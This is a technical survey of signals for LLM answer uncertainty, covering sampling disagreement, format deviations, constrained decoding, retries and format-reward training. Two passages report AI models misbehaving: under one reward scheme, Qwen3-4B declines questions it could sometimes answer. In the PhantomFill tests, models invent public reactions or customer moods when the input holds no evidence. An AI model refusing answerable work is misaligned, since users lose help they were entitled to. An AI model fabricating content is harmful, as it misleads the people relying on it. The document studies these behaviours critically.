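Token probabilities have an advantage over deviations because they are available for every answer. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) used the probability of the answer token as a confidence score for 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo and was generally higher for more accurate models. The models were overconfident, but their probabilities still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. These models are now old, though Cook and Song's result of about 0.76 with newer open models falls in the same range.

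An evaluator can also choose how many answers to question by moving the threshold, which is impossible with a yes/no flag. Plaut and colleagues set the threshold using only 20 labelled questions. They then gave each model one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducted one or two points for a wrong answer. Abstaining below the threshold improved the scores substantially.

When the provider hides token probabilities, the evaluator can ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Arana, Carandang and colleagues tested this in *When Models Hesitate* (2026), using 130 prompts and four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They drew five replies to each prompt and took the majority answer. About 19% of the majority answers were wrong, close to the 20% in the invented example, so the two flags are easy to compare.

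| | Invented format flag | Any disagreement among five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 3.6% | 19% |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 56% | 62% |
| Errors flagged | 10% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the unflagged answers | 81% | 90% |
| AUROC as a yes/no signal | 0.54 | 0.76 |

A flagged answer is about equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but disagreement catches six times as many errors because it occurs much more often.

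The comparison slightly favors disagreement, because 30 of the 130 prompts had no factual answer to get wrong. For these prompts, such as a request for three colors in a JSON array, the recorded "answer" was only whether the reply met the constraint. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.96 on them, compared with 0.68 on school maths and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions. The high figure implies that when a model usually failed a constraint, it often met it in at least one of the five replies, so a single reply can be a poor guide to whether the model can follow a format.

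Disagreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Arana and colleagues found 40 such errors among 421 stable answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a much worse problem on harder questions, taken from GPQA and the AIME maths competition. It audited 265,000 replies collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. Across models and prompts, the rank correlation between how often a model's answers agreed and whether its majority answer was correct was only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1's answers agreed at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

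Ding also compared three signals on the same 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Their correlations with correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, the differences between the signals could be noise, but none was reliable enough to use alone. The software could read the stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and only 3 of the 50 maths problems.

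GPT-4.1 is no longer current, but a smaller check on Claude models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

These confident errors may occur because a model settles on a mistake early. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes a distinction between committed failures, where the model locks onto a wrong line of reasoning near the start, and persistent uncertainty, where it never settles. Nothing in a committed failure would cause the model to break the template at the answer line. Deviations should be more common under persistent uncertainty, though the proposal concerns token-level uncertainty and doesn't address templates.

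A model may notice a problem with a question and still answer in the required format. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from maths questions and told models to write "ABSTAIN" if no option was right. In one case, GPT-5 mini calculated 1.58198, noted that 1.618 was the closest option, and wrote "Answer: E". The doubt shows only in the reasoning, so a parser that reads just the last line would miss it. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option in 20.7% of its valid replies to these questions, and GPT-5 did so in 11.6%.

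Hedged wording might reveal some of this doubt. Kelly and colleagues had a language model look for hedging in wrong answers and found it in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They didn't label the right answers, so these figures can't show whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. But the figures suggest that the absence of a hedge is a weaker sign of a right answer in some companies' models than in others.

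### From a log to a warning

Recording deviations takes no extra work, so they can still be worth keeping as a minor signal. The log should include the raw replies, because they can show why parsing failed. In *STEMGym* (2026), which had models guide a simulated electron microscope, nearly all of GPT-5 mini's replies failed to parse. The researchers rewrote the parser, but the failure rate stayed near 100% because most of the replies were empty or cut off.

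*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) recommends recording why the reply ended, whether it contained a final answer, what the parser did and how long the reply was. It keeps these separate from the verdict on correctness. An evaluator looking for deviations should also record the model version, the template and the attempt number.

It also helps to run two parsers on every reply. Kim and Jung used a strict parser to measure compliance with the template and a more tolerant one to read the answers. Replies that only the tolerant parser can read are the most useful for this purpose, because they deviate from the template but still contain an answer to check.

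**Repeated samples** show whether a deviation was a chance event. Suppose that in the invented example, each question the model gets wrong has a 10% chance of a deviation every time, and each question it gets right has a 2% chance. The probability of at least one deviation in five replies is then

$$1-(1-0.10)^5 = 41\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.02)^5 = 10\%$$

With four more replies per question, the flag would catch about 82 of the 200 errors instead of 20, and its AUROC would rise from 0.54 to 0.66. But the extra replies add nothing if the model breaks the template on the same few questions every time. Repeated sampling also takes as much compute as measuring disagreement between the answers, so an evaluator who does it should use both signals.

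Estimating how often right and wrong answers deviate from the required format requires labelled questions, and each estimate applies only to one model, template and type of question. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), the software couldn't match 13.2% of Claude Haiku's replies to a valid answer on one legal dataset, 3.8% on another and 0.6% on a third. The rate doesn't always rise with difficulty. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that EuroLLM 1.7B failed to give a readable answer to 98.7% of elementary science questions but only 69.9% of the much harder MMLU-Pro questions.

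When deviations are rare, an evaluator needs many labelled replies to estimate how often they accompany wrong answers. With 36 flags, as in the invented example, the estimate that 56% are wrong has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 70%. The 20 labelled questions that were enough to set a threshold on token probabilities would probably contain one flag or none. To collect 36 flags from Claude Sonnet 4 at its highest rate, an evaluator would need about 80,000 labelled replies. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) planned to analyse which conditions led to unparsed replies, but had to drop the analysis because there were only 15 in 61,459 calls.

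The scoring rule must not create the link the evaluator wants to measure, as it did in the earlier example where missing confidence was set to zero. Plaut and colleagues used that rule for unparseable replies, but it probably had little effect because most of their models nearly always used the right format. *The Hot Mess of AI* gave every option the same probability when Llama 3 or Gemma 3 produced no readable answer, which treats a format failure as complete doubt. To test a flag fairly, someone has to read the deviating replies and judge their answers by content.

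**Combining signals** is worthwhile only if the deviation adds information that the other signals lack. Suppose an answer that varies between samples has a 62% chance of being wrong, and the reply also breaks the template. Multiplying the odds by five, as in the formula above, raises that chance to 89%. This is correct only if variation and deviations are unrelated both among right answers and among wrong ones. If both come from the same doubt, the calculation counts it twice. A safer method is to group the labelled questions by how much their answers vary, then check within each group whether deviating replies are wrong more often.

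Ding averaged the ranks from the three confidence signals. The average had a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 or more for each signal alone, but it ranked answers no better than agreement did.

Another model's answer can help catch confident mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even in the 5% of cases where a model's answers varied least, disagreement with other models was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. But agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. In the audit, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got the same 14 GPQA questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them.

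*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of 16 African languages and English, examined the effect of including replies whose stated confidence could not be read. Counting these replies as wrong and assigning them the model's average confidence raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.029 in the African languages and by 0.051 in English.

A flag based on format deviations needs rechecking whenever the model or template changes. Kim and Jung moved the Gemini 2.5 models to an appendix because too many of the models' replies were incomplete or unreadable, but they kept Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, which went through the same process, in the main results. A flag tuned on the older models would have been of little use on the newer ones.

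A sudden change in the deviation rate is useful even without labels. If the true rate is 3.6%, a batch of 1,000 replies will usually contain between 24 and 48 deviations. A batch with 80 probably means something has changed, such as the model's version, the length limit or the mix of questions. The evaluator should read a sample of the new failures before treating them as a rise in doubt.

### Passing verbose replies to a stronger model

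Zhang and colleagues, who linked wordy replies to uncertainty, also tested switching to another model when a reply is wordy. Their cascade algorithm orders the models from weak to strong and sends the question to the weakest first. If the reply has three tokens or fewer, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise it tries the next model. It returns the last model's reply whatever its length.

On Qasper, a dataset of questions about research papers, passing Mistral 7B's verbose replies to GPT-4o cut the share of verbose replies from 63.81% to 16.60%. GPT-4o alone gave verbose replies 31.79% of the time. The abstract gives 16.16% for Qasper, but that is the average over all five datasets.

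Much of this fall would occur even if the two models' verbosity were unrelated, because the cascade's reply is verbose only when both models are verbose on the same question. On Qasper, the rate would then be 0.6381 × 0.3179, or 20.3%, well below the rate for either model. The table gives averages over the five datasets, with the last column calculated in the same way.

| Cascade | Weaker model | Stronger model | Cascade | If unrelated |
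|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, then GPT-4o | 53.6% | 29.4% | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 26.5% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, then Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 7.5% |

Mistral and GPT-4o were verbose on nearly unrelated sets of questions, while the other pairs of models overlapped somewhat more. The small overlap suggests that much of the verbosity came from each model's own tendencies. If hard questions were the main cause, the overlap should be large, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

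Fewer verbose replies don't necessarily mean better answers. Zhang and colleagues measured answer quality separately, with the F1 score, and compared the cascade with a random choice between the two models at the same average cost. The cascade scored higher on every dataset, and the cascade of Gemma and Gemini also scored higher than either model alone. The random choice also sent some questions to the stronger model, so the cascade's gain over it came from selecting which questions to send.

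But F1 rewards brevity as well as correctness. It combines recall with precision, the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer. If the right answer is "16.5", the reply "16.5" scores 1, while "Average sentence length: 16.5 words" scores 0.33 because only one of its five words matches. Replacing the longer reply with the shorter one would triple the score without correcting anything. Some of the cascade's advantage may therefore come from shorter wording. Comparing recall before and after the switch would better show how many answers improved.

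Whether a switch helps also depends on how well the second model answers the flagged questions. In the invented example, 16 of the 36 flagged answers are already right, so the second model has to get more than 44% of those questions right to raise accuracy. If it got 70% right, overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 80.9%.

Ding found a case where switching did harm. A cascade that sent low-agreement GPQA questions to larger GPT-4.1 models reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 34% for random routing and 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini on every question. The full-size GPT-4.1, which received the hardest questions in the cascade, scored only 33% when it answered every question.

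## What enforcing the format does to the signal

A format deviation can signal a doubtful answer only if developers log it. Those whose software needs valid replies often remove deviations first, by blocking every token that would break the format, retrying until a reply parses, or training the model to comply. Developers who block or retry can still record what the model would have written, because neither method changes the model, but training changes its probabilities and may remove the signal.

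### Masking and renormalising

Constrained decoding works on one token at a time. Suppose a template allows only a letter from A to D, and the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "The", 0.30 to "C" and 0.10 to "B" (invented numbers).

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software works out which tokens the format allows next. Here they are the four letters.
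3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is the masking step.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.40, so that they add up to 1. "C" now has 0.75 and "B" has 0.25.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the reply and starts again.

For a token $v$ and a set of allowed tokens $A$, the new probability is

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/\alpha & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \alpha = \sum_{w \in A} p(w)$$

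The result would be identical if the model had given 0.75 to "C" and 0.25 to "B" from the start. The mask preserves the model's doubt between B and C but removes its preference for opening with "The". Cook and Song used this remaining information when they read the probabilities of category names under constrained decoding. A developer who saves only the text loses this information too. When Cook and Song scored the text alone, they had to give every constrained answer a confidence of 100%.

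Masking can also change which answer comes out when a reply is longer than one token. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example with strings of five binary digits. The format allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, so each of the 17 valid strings should come up 1/17 of the time. Under masking, 00000 comes up half the time. Both digits are valid first tokens, so the model starts with 0 in half of its replies, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid string, not how many valid strings it can lead to.

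The same effect can turn an expression of doubt into an answer. Suppose a template allows only "Yes" or "No", and without a mask the model would write "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 10% of the time and "No idea" 50% of the time. Both "Yes" and "No" are valid first tokens, so the mask changes nothing at the first step, and the model begins 60% of its replies with "No". At the second step the mask blocks "idea", so all of those replies end as "No". The log then shows "No" as the more common answer, although without the mask the model would have answered "Yes" four times as often as "No" and said it didn't know half the time.

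Valid-answer mass at the first token is 1.00, so it would not reveal this. The drop comes one step later, after "No", where the format allows only the end of the reply, which has a probability of one in six.

An exact correction would weight each allowed token by the chance that the model goes on to finish a valid reply. In the binary example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the weighting restores the 1/17. This chance is usually impractical to calculate, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate it from 1,000 unconstrained replies per format. On average, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the output and the model's own distribution over valid replies was four to five times smaller with the correction than with masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long. In the yes/no example, an ideal correction would restore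 the balance between "Yes" and "No" but would still delete "No idea".

### Feasible mass

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the total $\alpha$ the feasible mass. It is the valid-answer mass from earlier sections, measured at every step of the reply. They use $\log(1/\alpha)$ to measure how far the mask changes the model's distribution at each step, and call the expected sum over the reply the projection tax. Forcing a token that had a probability of 0.05 adds 4.3 bits to the sum, and forcing one that had a probability of 0.95 adds 0.07 bits.

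The sum can be large even when the model has little uncertainty about the answer. Most tokens in a short JSON reply are brackets, quotation marks and field names, and the format often allows only one token in those positions. A model that would otherwise write "The answer is 14" may give the opening bracket very little probability, even if it would give 14 a probability close to 1 when it reached the answer. Reddy and colleagues conclude that low feasible mass often comes from such tokens rather than from the lack of a solution.

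A model can also be uncertain without any change in feasible mass, the probability it assigns to tokens the format allows. If an answer field accepts any text and the model is split evenly between 14 and 27, both answers are allowed, so the uncertainty would appear only in the entropy.

Even the entropy can mislead when the format leaves no room for intermediate steps. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a JSON object with a single answer field. Under masking, the model spread its probability over several numbers and answered 27, with a probability of 0.46. The right answer is 14; 27 is the value of 2x − 1. When the model first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the JSON with the draft in its prompt, it gave 14 a probability of nearly 1. The model's earlier uncertainty was real, but the format had caused it. This is one example, but drafting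 first also improved results more widely. On school maths, it raised the share of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers that were both right and valid from 15.2% to 39.0%.

A developer could keep punctuation out of the measurement by adapting Cook and Song's method. They arranged the permitted category names in a tree and scored only the tokens where the tree branches, such as the second word of "very positive" and "very negative". Skipping the forced tokens worked about as well as scoring whole names. The developer could likewise total feasible mass separately for forced tokens and for points where the model had a choice.

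### Whether constraints harm the answers

Enforcement might also change how many answers are wrong, but the evidence conflicts. Reddy and colleagues tested six models on competition maths and found that describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues, however, had found that most of the loss came from asking for a format.

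Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself does no harm. Their proof holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and assumes that the format allows the right answer $Y^*$. The mask then never blocks a token of $Y^*$, and at each step it divides that token's probability by a feasible mass of at most 1:

$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

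Masking can therefore only raise the chance of the right answer or leave it unchanged. In the binary example, each of the 16 strings that start with 1 has a probability of 1/32 with or without a mask. Retrying until a string is valid would raise that to 1/17, so a mask can be no worse than having no mask and still be worse than retrying.

The assumption that a mask leaves the model's reasoning unchanged may explain much of the disagreement. A mask that allows only an answer field stops the model from working the problem out first, which it could do with the same prompt and no mask. If Reddy and colleagues used such a format for the competition problems, as they did for the equation, their mask removed the reasoning as well as the formatting errors.

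Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using simple formats. With the same prompt and expected format, replies under two combined constraints consistently beat unconstrained replies. One constraint enforced the structure, and the other ruled out impossible answers, such as a number above 999 in a contest where every answer is between 0 and 999. In a task where models had to join the last letters of four names, requiring exactly four letters in the final answer raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7% to 66.1% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 86.8% to 89.9%.

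The four-letter rule can repair a mistake or hide it. For Maria, Kevin, Ruth and Omar, the correct answer is "anhr". If the model was about to stop at "anh", preventing it from stopping there may lead it to add the "r". But if it skipped the "h" and wrote "anr", it has to add some fourth letter. The answer is still wrong, but a length check can no longer catch it. Accuracy can therefore rise while the remaining errors become harder to find. Under the constraints, a third of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were still wrong, and their format didn't distinguish them from the correct ones.

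### Retrying until a reply parses

Suppose a model breaks the format on 40% of its tries at one question and 1% at another, and the software retries until a reply parses. The first question takes 1.67 tries on average and the second takes 1.01, but both end with one correctly formatted reply. If the software saves only that reply, the difference in failure rates is lost.

Recording the number of retries recovers part of the difference between the two kinds of question. In a test with 100 questions of the first kind and 900 of the second, about 40 of the first and 9 of the second would need a retry. About 82% of the retried questions would then be of the first kind, but 60 questions of that kind would pass on the first try. The retry count still doesn't show whether uncertainty caused the format failures.

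Retrying until a reply is valid, called rejection sampling, does preserve the relative probabilities of the valid answers, which masking can distort. When the model samples its replies in the yes/no example, the first valid one would be "Yes" 80% of the time. Özgü and colleagues point out that this method can take a very large number of tries.

Valid replies may come from the model's more confident attempts. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a question, 60 are valid, with 54 choosing C and 6 choosing B. The other 40 break the format, and a reader finds that 20 lean towards C and 20 towards B. Agreement on C is 90% among the valid replies but 74% across all 100. A developer who discards failed attempts and measures confidence by agreement would report 90%. Cook and Song discarded unreadable replies in this way when they drew ten per question, though format errors were rare in their tests.

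### Training for the format

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The reward for valid format is usually the same whether the model is certain or guessing, so complying gets the highest score in both cases. If the training succeeds, off-format openings such as "The" and "No idea" become less likely even when the model is unsure. Recording the probabilities before masking can't recover this sign of uncertainty, because training has already changed them.

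*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models were rewarded for following the format as well as for correctness and confidence. With an XML-like template, a fully valid reply earned 0.5, each tag that appeared exactly once earned 0.1, and a valid confidence earned 1. With JSON, following the format earned between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset.

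Compliance didn't always last beyond training. By the end of training on DeepMath-103K, a set of hard maths problems, Qwen3-4B followed the format at least 90% of the time. Yet in the test, more than half of its replies were invalid under three of the reward schemes. The rate of invalid replies was below 20% under most of the other schemes. On questions about text passages, it was below 4% under every scheme.

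These failures occurred even though the software masked invalid tokens during the test. Masking guarantees a valid reply only if the reply finishes, a condition stated in the proof in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026). A JSON object cut off by the length limit has no closing bracket. Tan and colleagues suggest truncation as one possible cause, along with poor generalisation beyond the training problems. They also mention that the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed from 1 in training to 0.7 in the test. They didn't test these explanations.

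The models' uncertainty seems a less likely cause. Of the three schemes with high failure rates, one rewarded only correctness, one was tilted towards overconfidence and one towards underconfidence. A scheme between the last two had a lower failure rate. This irregular pattern looks more like unstable training than an effect of uncertainty. If truncation was the main cause, the deviations that got past the mask were a sign of long replies.

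Another result from the study shows that a reward can move doubt into valid replies. Under one scheme, a right answer with confidence $c$ earned $1 - 2(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earned $-2c^2$. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right, and states it honestly, can then expect to earn

$$p\,[1 - 2(1-p)^2] - (1-p)\,2p^2 = p(2p-1)$$

The expected reward for an honest guess is negative whenever $p$ is below one half; at $p = 0.3$ it is −0.12. Writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 counts as a wrong answer but receives a reward of 0, which is higher than the expected reward for an honest guess in this range.

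Tan and colleagues tested this on questions that came with text passages, two of which were needed for the answer. They removed one of the two from the medium questions and both from the hard ones. Qwen3-4B declined to answer 3% of the easy questions, 32% of the medium ones and 53% of the hard ones. When it was rewarded for correctness alone, the rates were 0.2%, 2% and 6%. Tan and colleagues regard the behaviour as a fault because the model gives up on questions it could sometimes get right. It answered 14% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 21% when rewarded for correctness alone.

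Some developers train with the mask applied, as *GrammarRL* (2026) proposes. The reward then depends on which of the allowed tokens the model chooses, so it has little direct effect on their total probability, the feasible mass. Feasible mass could drift during such training for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty, so a developer would have to recheck its link with errors after training.

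### What a developer can keep

Valid-answer mass is the easiest evidence to save when token probabilities are available. The software already has the probabilities of all tokens before it applies the mask, so it only has to store the total for the allowed ones. It should do this at every step, including the one where the reply ends. Otherwise it could miss replies like "No idea", which begin with an allowed answer and break the format only at the next word.

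The first unconstrained reply contains more information. A developer who uses the draft method already gets this reply, but otherwise it requires an extra call to the model. A random sample of questions is enough to track the overall deviation rate.

Software that retries should save the number of retries and the text of each failed attempt.

### A permitted way to say "unsure"

A developer can also add a field or option for "unsure", but many models don't use it. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models about the public reaction to social media posts. The input showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, so any description of the reaction was invented. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

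| Model | Prose | JSON with "insufficient evidence" | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 always invented a reaction without the option and never did with it. The option helped the open models little or not at all. Usman also ran five of them with constrained decoding that allowed "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, the models never used it for the overall sentiment and never left the themes or the sample reaction blank, but they used it 12 times for the level of controversy.

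Haiku's 0% with required fields came entirely from format deviations. It refused in prose all 40 times, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. In a second test, Haiku and Sonnet had to report a customer's mood and quote the customer from a support call. Both broke the format in 20 of 20 trials when the call had no transcript, and filled in every field correctly in 20 of 20 when it had one. Deviations therefore separated answerable from unanswerable tickets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

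This is the clearest case for the strong form of the hypothesis, but the conditions were extreme. The evidence was missing altogether, which is different from being unsure which of two plausible answers is right, and the request for a word-for-word quotation made its absence obvious. Sonnet also filled in the form for 90% of the social media posts, where the evidence was equally absent. A mask would do the most damage where deviations signal uncertainty this well, because it would make the refusals impossible.

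The type of field also matters. On the tickets without a transcript, GPT-5.5 invented a mood in all 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed list. In the free-text field for the quotation, it wrote that no quote was available and never invented one. A developer who can't add "unsure" to a list could put an optional text field beside it, although Usman didn't test this.
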